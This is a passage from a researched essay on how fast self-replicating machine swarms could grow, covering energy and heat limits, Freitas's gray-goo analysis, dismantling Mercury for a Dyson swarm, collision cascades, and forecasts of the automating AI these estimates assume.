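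The faster the robots multiply, the more of the energy budget goes into building new ones. The next table shows how many robots 10¹⁶ watts could support while their number keeps doubling at different speeds. It leaves out the energy needed for factories and everything else.

| Doubling time | Power per robot, including building new ones | Robots supported |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 100 watts | 100 trillion |
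| 1 year | about 190 watts | 53 trillion |
| 1 month | about 1,150 watts | 9 trillion |
| 1 week | about 4,700 watts | 2 trillion |
| 6 hours | about 128,000 watts | 78 billion |

This rules out Forethought's median extrapolation, in which robots double every few hours by the time they reach Earth's carrying capacity. If 10¹⁴ robots doubled every six hours, they would need about 60 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Materials that take less energy to make could reduce this severalfold at most. Growth would have to slow down well before the swarm reached carrying capacity, and once the swarm used all the power available, its mass would grow by a fixed amount each year. Each doubling would then take twice as long as the one before.

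A swarm could escape these limits by leaving Earth, for instance by using solar power in space to dismantle Mercury.

### Heat from runaway microscopic replicators

Waste heat could also make a dangerous swarm easier to notice. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) studies microscopic machines that would eat living things for carbon and energy, a scenario Drexler called "gray goo". If heat is ignored, the descendants of a single replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert the whole biosphere in a little over two hours. Wind would take about a month to spread the machines from one place, but releasing them at 10,000 sites would cut that to six hours.

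Freitas then assumes that making a kilogram of replicators releases 100 MJ of heat and calculates how hot Earth would get during the last doubling. His model starts from an average temperature of 8°C. The last column shows the result for a hypothetical chemistry that releases a thousandth as much heat.

| Average temperature of Earth | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
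| 12°C | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks | about 1 hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Replicators that multiplied quickly would release enough heat to boil the organisms they were consuming. If they had to stay below 27°C, they would reach the heat limit when they made up only 0.001 percent of the biomass, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. Freitas considers 4°C of warming close to the point where people would immediately notice, so he concludes that a swarm could be fast or hard to detect, but not both. Nobody has a design that would use as little as 0.1 MJ per kilogram. Plants and other organisms that fix carbon use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon.

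The times in the table seem too long. They imply that the last doubling releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, but Freitas calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. Replicators that lived on biomass could not produce more heat than it contains. Correcting for this would shorten the 20 months to about four, or to two if only half of the biosphere were left for the last doubling. The trade-off between speed and heat would remain, but there would be much less time to respond.

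McCluskey, replying to the paper, objects that the replicators would not need to convert everything quickly. They could kill living things by cutting them into small pieces and leave most of the chemical processing, and most of the heat, for later. They could also move heat away from the areas where they were still feeding. The first objection is stronger, because Freitas's limit applies to making more replicators, and destroying life may take far less energy.

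Solar-powered replicators would be even harder to detect by their heat. Freitas imagines airborne machines that take carbon from the air, and the energy floor determines how fast they replicate. A smaller unit catches more sunlight for its mass, so its replication time shrinks in proportion to its width, following the cube-root rule rather than the quarter-power fit. At 100 MJ per kilogram, a unit one micrometre in radius would need 3 to 15 hours to collect the energy for a copy, and a unit a tenth as wide would need a tenth of that time.

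Such machines could block out the Sun in two days. After that they would shade one another, and their numbers would stop growing exponentially. Freitas thinks present-day instruments would detect a 1 percent dimming of sunlight, but only three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Dust monitors like those in chip factories might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final number, which would still give only about 14 hours' warning. He proposes having defensive machines ready in advance, and with so little warning, the defence would depend almost entirely on them.

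## The mass budget, from a lunar factory to a dismantled planet

A swarm's final mass determines how many times its seed has to double, and the swarm can keep doubling only while it has material within reach. The table starts from NASA's 100-tonne seed.

| Target | Mass (tonnes) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar industry in Metzger and colleagues' full-speed plan | 40,000 | 9 |
| Machinery of a large economy | about 3 billion | 25 |
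| Iron film 0.001 mm thick around the Sun, at Mercury's distance | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 52 |
| All of Mercury | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 61–62 |

The mass in the second row is a guess. It is the $34 trillion of capital in Binder's model of American industry divided by an assumed cost of $10 per kilogram. At $1 per kilogram, the mass would be ten times greater, which would add 3.3 doublings.

At one doubling a year, a swarm would match that economy after 25 years and use up Mercury about 37 years later, although Mercury is a hundred billion times heavier. This assumes that the swarm can reach all of the planet's material as easily as the material it mines first.

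### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known schedule for a target this size comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They calculate that machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days and turn half of it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could have enough energy to send probes to every galaxy within reach, and found that the launches would use about as much energy as the Sun puts out in six hours.

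They use exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what people could build before anyone can build it. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task. They expect self-replicators and AI at some point "over the next few millennia", and the 31 years begin only after that.

The schedule depends on five inputs:

- The seed is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
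- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable power on Mercury.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Turning rock into collectors and moving them into the right orbits takes five years.

The energy figures are sound. Leaving Mercury requires a speed of about 4,250 metres a second, which takes ½ × 4,250², or 9 million joules (9 MJ), per kilogram. Taking the whole planet apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. That averages only 5.4 MJ per kilogram, because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks.

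Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the seed catches 9 gigawatts. A third of that, 3 gigawatts, becomes usable power. A tenth of the usable power, 0.3 gigawatts, lifts 33 kilograms of material a second, or a little over a million tonnes a year. Half of the material is usable, which is enough for about 134 square kilometres of new collectors a year at 3.92 kilograms per square metre.

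Each collector therefore takes less than three days to supply the energy needed to lift its replacement, and almost all the delay comes from the five-year turnaround. One square kilometre of collectors grows to about 670 square kilometres after ten years and about 230,000 after fifteen. The lag equation used earlier for an automated economy, g = a × e^(−gL), gives the long-run growth rate. With a = 134 and L = 5, g is 0.98 a year, which means the collector area doubles every eight and a half months.

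If the five years were the doubling time, as people sometimes assume, the 55 doublings from one square kilometre to a complete swarm would take about 276 years.

This simplified version of the model takes 35 years to dismantle Mercury, compared with 31 in the paper. In both versions, the swarm is still unfinished when the planet is gone. Armstrong and Sandberg find that most of the mass leaves in the last four years, and rock takes five years to become a working collector. The swarm would therefore be complete in about year 36 on their schedule, or year 40 in the simplified version. In the simplified version, only about 0.5 percent of the collectors are working when the last rock leaves.

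### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time in the simplified model and gives the time to finish a swarm that surrounds the Sun. These times don't account for heat or any other limit on growth.

| Change | Doubling time | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 40 years |
| Turnaround of 1 year | 2.3 months | 11 years |
| Turnaround of 10 years | 15 months | 72 years |
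| Collectors ten times lighter | 6 months | 29 years |
| Iron film 0.001 mm thick | 4 months | 20 years |
| Seed 100 times larger | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| Seed 100 times smaller | 8.5 months | 45 years |

Turnaround time matters most, and the build time is nearly proportional to it. Making the seed 100 times larger saves less than five years.

Collector mass matters more than seed size because lighter collectors both speed up growth and reduce the total mass the swarm needs. Armstrong and Sandberg get their figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere the size of its orbit, not from an engineering requirement. That gives a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They expect a real collector to be a film about 0.001 millimetres thick on a frame of stiffer struts. The film alone would weigh about 8 grams per square metre.

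The model leaves out the mass of the mines, launchers and factories, which would have to multiply as fast as the collectors. The seed's panels alone would weigh about 3,900 tonnes at the paper's density, 39 times as much as NASA's whole lunar seed. If each kilogram of collectors required nine kilograms of other equipment made from the same material, the doubling time would rise from eight and a half months to thirteen and a half. The swarm would still grow fast, but Mercury would provide enough material for only a tenth as many collectors.

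The energy budget also leaves out tilting the collectors' orbits. To surround the Sun, many collectors have to orbit at a steep angle to Mercury's path. Tilting an orbit by 60 degrees at Mercury's distance from the Sun means changing a collector's velocity by 48 kilometres a second, which takes over a hundred times as much energy as leaving Mercury. The pressure of sunlight could tilt the orbits instead, but this would take at least a century for a mirror of 3.92 kilograms per square metre, compared with less than a year for the thin film. So the five-year turnaround looks plausible for light collectors, but heavy ones would need much more power.

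### When growth stops being exponential

Once a swarm can add only a fixed amount each year, a target ten times larger takes ten times as long. The build time therefore depends far more on the point where exponential growth ends than on the exact size of the seed.

#### Reaching the edge of the supply

*On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes* (Osmanov, 2019) shows how this can happen. It proposes probes a ten-thousandth of a millimetre in radius that fly through a cloud of hydrogen and copy themselves from the gas they sweep up. Their replication time is proportional to their width, as it is for the airborne replicators powered by sunlight.

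Osmanov puts the replication time at about six years for probes that fly through a dense cloud at 1 percent of the speed of light. In the 650 years they take to cross the cloud, 100 probes would become about 6 × 10³³. But the paper's own formula gives a replication time of about 30 hours for probes this small, so their number would grow faster while the gas lasted.

Growth slows when the probes reach the edge of the cloud. Osmanov and Berezhiani (2021) point out in *Prospects of SETI by small size optical telescopes* that new probes there have to travel further to find material, and that some parts of the swarm may run out before others. The longer journey delays each copy, although the probes work as well as before.

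If a swarm spreads over a flat region of radius R and its area grows at a fractional rate g, its edge must move outwards at gR/2. For a swarm on Mercury that doubles every year, this is at most about 7 kilometres a day. A swarm doubling every year across a region as wide as the asteroid belt would need about 4 kilometres a second, which spacecraft can manage. If it doubled every month, it would need more than 50 kilometres a second.

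#### Working through a surface

A swarm on Mercury can at first increase its output by opening new mines, but once mines cover the planet, it can do so only by digging faster in the ones it has.

In the simplified model, about three-quarters of Mercury is left one year before the dismantling ends. To remove the rest in that year, machines would have to lower the whole surface by an average of 6 kilometres a day. At only 10 metres a day, reaching the centre would take about 670 years, however many collectors were in orbit.

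Smaller bodies have weaker gravity and more surface for their mass. But *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post that tests the schedule, puts the mass of the whole asteroid belt at only 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than 1 percent of Mercury's. That is too little for the half-millimetre swarm but enough for the thin film, which would take a little over a quarter of the belt if half the material were usable.

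#### Running out of scarce elements

A swarm may also run out of one element long before it runs out of rock. If an element makes up a share s of the swarm and a share e of the source, the swarm can use at most

> e ÷ s

of the source's mass before that element is gone. Suppose one part in 10,000 of each collector is an element that makes up one part in a million of Mercury. The swarm could then grow to only 1 percent of Mercury's mass, however much iron remained. Reaching that limit costs it fewer than seven of its 61 or 62 doublings, but it can't make the rest at any speed without a substitute.

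Mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines avoid much of this problem, because they can be made mostly of iron. But Armstrong and Sandberg note that Mercury's core contains more iron than its surface, so machines would waste more rock at first unless the earliest collectors used less iron.

Scarcity can also slow copying from the start. Osmanov gives the probes the density of graphene, a form of carbon, but a cloud of pure hydrogen contains no carbon. Osmanov and Berezhiani estimate that probes a thousand times wider and five times as fast would take about two and a half years to replicate in hydrogen. In clouds with carbon monoxide, their estimate is 150 years at the same gas density and 1.5 years at a hundred times that density.

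#### Overheating the planet

Heat is the most serious objection to the 31-year schedule. Nine-tenths of the power sent to Mercury goes into processing or is lost, and most of it would end up as heat on the surface. Mercury can get rid of that heat only by radiating it.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that the Sun's entire output would heat Mercury's surface to about 97,000 kelvins (K). Even at the end of the schedule, the collectors in the simplified model deliver only about 6 × 10²³ watts, less than 0.2 percent of the Sun's output, but that would still heat the surface to about 19,000 K. Much of Mercury's rock and iron would melt at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material the post mentions, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at about 4,000 K.

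According to the post, the swarm would reach the heat limit after about two decades and then need decades to millennia more to finish dismantling Mercury. The next table gives the time to finish at different surface temperatures. As Mercury shrinks, its surface area and the energy needed to lift each kilogram fall in the same proportion, so at a fixed temperature the swarm removes the same mass each year.

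| Surface temperature | All of Mercury, if half the power lifts material | All of Mercury, if a tenth does | Thin-film swarm, if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 22,000 years | 200,000 years | 400 years |
| 2,000 K | 1,400 years | 13,000 years | 25 years |
| 3,000 K | 280 years | 2,500 years | 5 years |
| 4,000 K | 90 years | 790 years | 2 years |

When the surface reaches 2,000 K, the swarm has lifted only about 0.01 percent of Mercury. Heat then ends exponential growth, and faster turnaround no longer helps. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter, since exponential growth will finish the swarm in a few cycles of mining and construction. Their argument holds for the size of the seed, but not for heat.

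Lighter collectors largely solve the problem. A thin-film swarm needs only about 0.2 percent of Mercury's mass, so even at 2,000 K the machines could lift enough material in about 25 years. Building a swarm around the Sun within a century therefore seems physically possible, but dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years does not, unless engineers can keep the heat off the surface.

The post considers several ways to do that. Machines could pump heat into the planet, but the heat would spread only about 25 metres through the rock in a decade. Heavy satellites could fly low and catch material thrown up from the ground, absorbing much of the heat. Rings around the planet could hold up huge radiators. None of these ideas has a worked-out design, and each would add equipment that the swarm would have to copy.

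### Other estimates of the build time

A complete swarm that turned a third of sunlight into power would recover Mercury's binding energy in about four hours, so the early criticism that the Mercury plan would waste energy is much weaker than the one about heat. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports that the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, with the astronomer Phil Plait's help, calculated that the collectors would take 174 years to recover the energy spent on dismantling the planet. To take that long, the swarm would have to collect less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

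Older estimates are far longer. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search for such structures around other stars, estimates that construction would probably take much more than 1,000 years. It compares the project to cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took 100 to 1,000 years. That comparison is of little use for estimating how long a self-replicating swarm would take, because those projects didn't produce more builders as they went.

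According to the same paper, Freeman Dyson, who proposed the idea in 1960, thought growth of about 1 percent a year could reach this scale in 3,000 to 4,000 years. That is 43 to 57 doublings of about 70 years each, close to the 55 that the Mercury plan needs, so the two estimates differ almost entirely because of the doubling time.

According to the 2008 paper, taking Jupiter apart would require energy on the order of 800 years of the Sun's output, compared with 80 minutes for Mercury. The paper calls this a bootstrap problem, because the builders need the energy before they have the swarm that would supply it.

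A much smaller project could still take decades. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes a swarm of satellites around Mars that would supply as much power as Earth uses. It allows four years to set up the first equipment and about fifty years in total from the first launch. The swarm would use some of its power to grow and send the rest to Earth, in proportions that can change over time. The paper estimates that the swarm would start supplying Earth by 2090 if planning began straight away and a large spacecraft landed on Mars in 2024, but no such spacecraft landed that year.

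In the simplified Mercury model, the swarm would produce that much power after about 11 years. The gap shows how much Armstrong and Sandberg gain by assuming full automation from the start. Shubov instead expects people to guide factories across the solar system and build a Dyson sphere first, and thinks only that civilisation might eventually build a factory that needs no people.

Forecasters doubt that anyone would start building a Dyson swarm soon, even with advanced AI. *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. By late 2025, 46 users had given it a combined probability of 0.3 percent. The forecast covers whether construction will have begun, so it doesn't contradict a build time of a few decades.

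Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the 2013 paper a striking example of exploratory engineering but says that almost nobody works out how hard such technologies would be to develop. Calculations like these can show that there is a way to build something without showing when anyone could do it.

### Keeping the swarm from destroying itself

A swarm dense enough to surround the Sun could collapse faster than anyone could build it. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how long its units would last if they lost control and their orbits became random. The average time before a unit hits another is roughly

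> orbital period ÷ (2π × F)

where F is the covering fraction, the share of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, F is 1 and the time is 0.16 years, or about two months.

The destruction itself would be much quicker. Units on crossing orbits hit each other at tens of kilometres a second and break into tiny fragments. Most fragments are too small to shatter another unit, but they blast out craters, and some of the crater debris is large enough to do so. In Lacki's model, this cascade destroys a complete swarm at Earth's distance in 0.0063 years, a little over two days. At Mercury's distance, where orbits are shorter and collisions faster, the same formulas give an average collision time of about two weeks and a cascade time of six hours.

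Armstrong and Sandberg don't consider collisions a major difficulty, because suitable orbits exist and the collectors would have plenty of energy for small corrections. This is reasonable while the guidance works, since orbits that never cross produce no collisions. Lacki's shortest collision times apply only to fully random orbits, but Lacki also finds that orderly belts don't delay the first collisions if enough randomness remains for units to meet, although they can reduce impact speeds.

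Even well-chosen orbits drift, because sunlight pushes the units off course and the gravity of planets or companion stars can make the orbits cross within millions of years. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that an abandoned swarm that can neither steer nor repair itself cannot avoid a cascade of collisions.

A sparser swarm would delay collisions, but lighter collectors wouldn't, because collision time depends on the area the collectors cover, not on their mass. If the swarm blocked 1 percent of sunlight at Mercury's distance, the average unit would go nearly four years before being hit. That is long enough to repair a failed control system, and the swarm would still catch about 200 billion times as much power as humanity uses.

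## The AI that the estimates take for granted

Nearly all the build times so far start on the day AI can run every stage of production, including maintenance and repair. Binder's one-year doubling time applies if AI can "do the cognitive work that humans do". Armstrong and Sandberg make building Dyson spheres conditional on "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation" (quoted in Muehlhauser (2014), *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*). 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* sets aside "whether or when this sort of digital worker will be ready".

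This premise of full automation combines four unknowns. When the AI arrives determines the first term of the build-time formula, and how long it takes to design and debug a seed determines most of the second. The AI's running cost and its skill with physical machines affect how fast the swarm can double.

### When it might arrive

Forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, was September 2027. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave Asterisk a median estimate of 50 years until AI can survive without people.

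Forecasts can also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. AI reaches that milestone when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Forecasts of powerful AI differ partly because they define it differently. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that a different definition can easily double or triple a forecast of a few years. She separates three thresholds. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can produce anything at all without people, parity when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output.

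Adequacy might let AI survive, but a swarm that had only just reached it could grow very slowly. Suppose that a stock of fully productive equipment makes 65 percent of its own value in new equipment each year, and that 5 percent of the stock wears out. If the swarm gets only a share q of full output from its equipment, it grows at

> g = 0.65q − 0.05

| Share of full output (q) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
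|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 14 months |
| 75% | 0.44 | 19 months |
| 25% | 0.11 | 6 years |
| 10% | 0.015 | 46 years |

Below about 8 percent, the swarm would shrink because its machines would wear out faster than it could replace them. The published doubling times for an automated economy assume something close to the top row.

Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The industries that make chips, power stations and robots would follow. When she wrote this in 2026, she thought AI agents doing all AI research by themselves would probably get stuck within weeks, although she wouldn't have been shocked to learn that they had already passed the threshold. In August, Binder wrote that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. He also wrote that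 his attempts to automate his own job had failed and that current systems were not close to AGI.

### What it would cost to run

A swarm has to build the computers that direct it, so it matters how much computing each robot needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough to match a brain. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent.

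Binder uses the middle value, 10¹⁵, at which a $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers. The table applies the same server price to Carlsmith's other figures.

| Operations per second needed to match a brain | Cost of computers per worker replaced |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $33 |
| 10¹⁵ | $3,300 |
| 10¹⁷ | $330,000 |
| 10²¹ | $3.3 billion |

Binder's $30,000 robot body replaces four workers, so it costs $7,500 per worker. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the computers cost less than the body, but at 10¹⁷ they cost more than 40 times as much. At that higher price, computers replacing workers who earn $40,000 a year would take eight years to pay for themselves, far too long for an economy that is supposed to double every year.

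The cost of running AGI would probably fall. Binder notes that AI is already far cheaper than people at tasks it can do, such as transcription and routine translation, and that the cost of a given capability falls quickly each year. He expects that AGI that was barely cost-competitive with human workers would be several times cheaper a year later. High running costs would therefore be more likely to delay the swarm than to slow it permanently, unless the true requirement is near the top of Carlsmith's range.

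Software is a bigger uncertainty than hardware. In 2020, a $10,000 processor could perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the Fugaku supercomputer could perform 4 × 10¹⁷, yet neither could do a person's job. Carlsmith's figures assume the right software exists, though he warns that it "may be very hard to create". They also leave out memory and how fast a computer can move data.

Training an AI takes much more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition system that took about a billion times more computing to train than it needs to classify one picture. A swarm's builders could train an AI once and copy it to every robot, so the computing needed for training mostly affects when the swarm can start.

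### Whether AI can handle machines as well as it reasons

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He also thinks robot hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons later began operating with them. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

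These examples are good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work when a person controls them, but weaker evidence that AI will soon control them equally well. An AI that could do every remote job could steer a robot by remote control, since that is a remote job too. But an AI could write software and prove theorems long before it could do every remote job.

Current systems fall short of the AI that the estimates assume. By August 2026, according to Binder, AI had begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. Robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models could run robot arms and fly drones. None of these tasks comes close to repairing a furnace or rebuilding a worn gearbox without help.

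Metzger and colleagues borrowed their robot forecast from Moravec, who expected abstract reasoning to come last, in 2050. His dates for the lizard and mouse levels look reasonable, since laundry-folding robots have to recognise what they are holding and researchers now train robots by trial and error. But AI learned a great deal of abstract reasoning decades before 2050, without a body that could use it. Progress in reasoning is therefore a poor guide to when robots will be able to run a mine.

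### How long a new seed would take to design and debug

Shubov estimated that part of a self-replicating factory would take hundreds of thousands of expert-years to design. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which 10 million AI workers become 270 million within a year. If those 270 million could divide 300,000 expert-years of work perfectly, they would finish in about ten hours.

Faster design work can shorten a project only so far, because much engineering work has to wait for the result of an earlier test. Suppose a seed needs 40 rounds of development, each with three months of design followed by three months of building and running a prototype, for a total of 20 years. If AI does the design work 100 times faster, each round still takes a little over three months and the project takes about 10 years. Doing the design work a million times faster would save only about one more month.

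AI could save much more time by reducing the number of tests. If better simulations cut the 40 rounds to 10, the project would take two and a half years. AI could also build each prototype faster and build many at once. But simulations are least reliable for machines unlike any that exist, and testing prototypes in parallel doesn't reveal wear any sooner.

A full test of self-replication takes at least as long as replication. NASA's Fertility Test requires a copy to make another copy, so a factory that copies itself in a year would need two years to pass. Feynman's Autofac would need only ten weeks. If each generation were slightly less accurate than its parent, and the fifth no longer worked, engineers would need five replication times to find out. They could test most parts separately first, but they would still have to run the complete cycle several times. A swarm of small, fast units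 would therefore take less time to debug as well as to grow.

Software is much easier for AI to test, since a program can run in seconds and a failed attempt wastes almost no time or money. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Among these, it predicts 90 percent reliability only for tasks that would take a person hours or days.

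That drop matters more in a factory. If a machine takes 100 steps to build, each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, and nobody can repair a mistake, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds. A swarm would therefore need to detect and correct its own errors, including errors in the machines that do the checking.

### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone, the "self-sufficient AI population", that would settle much of this uncertainty. This is a population of AI systems that, together with their chips, robots, mines and power stations, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would be a self-replicating system with full closure in both matter and information. She thinks it might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

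Lee, who debated the question with her in Asterisk, gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

#### Robot bodies

Cotra thinks poor control is the main reason today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Factories already make tens of thousands of them, so a much better AI would have robots to control as soon as it arrived.

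Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just the right force. The interviewer, Clara Collier, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors even to record what a hand feels. She also gives a common reply, that robots could combine other kinds of sensors, as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras' weaknesses.

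Lee worries about durability as much as dexterity. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot takes six weeks of continuous work to pay for itself. If it wore out after one week, it would produce less than it cost, and a swarm of such robots could not grow unless repairs were very cheap.

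Lee also points to how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the interview, Starship had sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, and the company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's software handled 99 percent of driving situations ten years ago, but predicting how long the last 1 percent would take proved very hard.

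#### The last few percent of the work

Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a humanoid that does everything. Many of the remaining tasks are in awkward places, such as a particular mine in Chile or under a building where someone has to crawl to connect a cable. He guesses that an AI-run society would still need tens of millions of people.

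Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. She thinks robots will learn physical work in a similar way.

Binder's reply about tasks left to people applies here too. If people did 1 percent of the work, output could grow a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, before labour ran short, though Lee's examples give good reason to doubt that workers could reach the remaining tasks. A swarm on the Moon or Mercury would have no such workforce nearby, and it would need 20 doublings to grow from 100 tonnes to 100 million tonnes. Lee's objection is therefore a much bigger problem for a swarm in space than for the first few years of an industrial boom on Earth.

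#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of workers know settings and fixes that no textbook contains.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, because automating those jobs is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee doubts that automating chip plants would be as profitable as she thinks, because the plants may already have automated most routine tasks.

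Her first reply is convincing for a swarm that copies existing plants, provided that AI companies get access to those plants. It is much less convincing for a lunar factory that makes motors and chips by new methods, because nobody has the knowledge to pass on to the AI. In that case, the AI would depend on the trial and error she describes in her second reply.

#### What would change their minds

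Cotra wants somebody to map everything that keeps AI running, from mines to data centres, and count the people it still needs. She guesses the number is in the tens of millions today and expects it to shrink if her forecast is right. She would also track how quickly robot hands improve, and ask whether anyone could build an excellent one with $100 million. She would lengthen her forecast for robots if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next few years.

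Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics improved rapidly but companies still built few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained essential. He says a rapid rise in the number built would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots had poor hands.

The recent growth in humanoid production therefore counts somewhat in Cotra's favour. But Lee's case depends mostly on how long the robots last and how much useful work they do, which shipment figures don't measure. His forecast is also about robots, while Cotra allows that very capable AI might instead develop small, self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee accepts that this might work but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

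### How hard the technology itself is

An AI that could run existing industry would still have to invent any machine that doesn't exist yet. In a July 2026 Epoch AI essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho find it plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce far better AI. They object that people then assume enough capable AI workers could build anything within a few years, without asking how hard each technology is to develop. They point out that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe.

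Epoch AI's essay proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it precisely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onwards.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and which machines they can control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

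Denain and Ho know of only one public example, Binder's solar power system that could double in weeks. But Binder does only part of the third step. He mainly calculates how quickly the system could multiply once it worked, and doesn't estimate how long AI would need to develop perovskite panels that last a year outdoors, or robots that can build every plant in the supply chain.

#### Is it worth trying?

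The essay answers three objections, starting with the claim that people have already done this work. Economists have estimated how AI would affect growth, but GDP figures don't show when anyone could build a particular machine. The breeding speed of fruit flies doesn't show this either. Exploratory engineering comes closest, but it usually makes no explicit assumptions about AI.

Denain and Ho cite two successes of exploratory engineering in reply to the objection that the future is too uncertain. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to show that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space but gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described a system of three communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before such satellites worked.

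Denain and Ho admit that they picked these cases because they support the argument, and that a full list of failures might look much worse. The cases also show that such work is little help in predicting timing, since Tsiolkovsky's equation would have been just as correct if engineers had taken 100 years to build the rocket.

The last objection is that nobody can predict what superintelligence would do. Denain and Ho answer that a weaker AI can provide a lower bound on what it could do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop molecular machines within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones could too. If the weaker AIs probably couldn't, people would at least know which extra abilities they disagree about.

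### Whether human-level AI is a cautious assumption

The lower-bound argument is also the strongest defence of Binder's estimate. He assumes AI that can do what people can do, with no new technology and no superintelligence, and calls these "conservative assumptions". A more capable AI could use the same methods and might find faster ones.

This is sound for the growth rate if the AI can match people at every task that production needs, including repairs, and if the other inputs are right. Under those conditions, extra intelligence could hardly slow growth. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that most objections to explosive growth are really objections to the idea that robots could replace workers.

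The defence fails if the first very capable AI has uneven abilities. An AI might surpass every mathematician and still be worse than an apprentice at finding a leak in a hydraulic pump. It would be better than the assumed human-level AI at some tasks and worse at others, so the estimate would no longer be a lower bound. The gap in 2026 between how well AI proves theorems and how well it folds boxes makes this a realistic possibility.

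A cautious assumption about AI also doesn't offset optimistic assumptions elsewhere. Binder's transition model, for example, assumes perfect coordination, and his main growth estimate makes only a small allowance for the loss of cheap oil. Smarter AI might fix both problems, but the argument would then rely on superintelligence after all.

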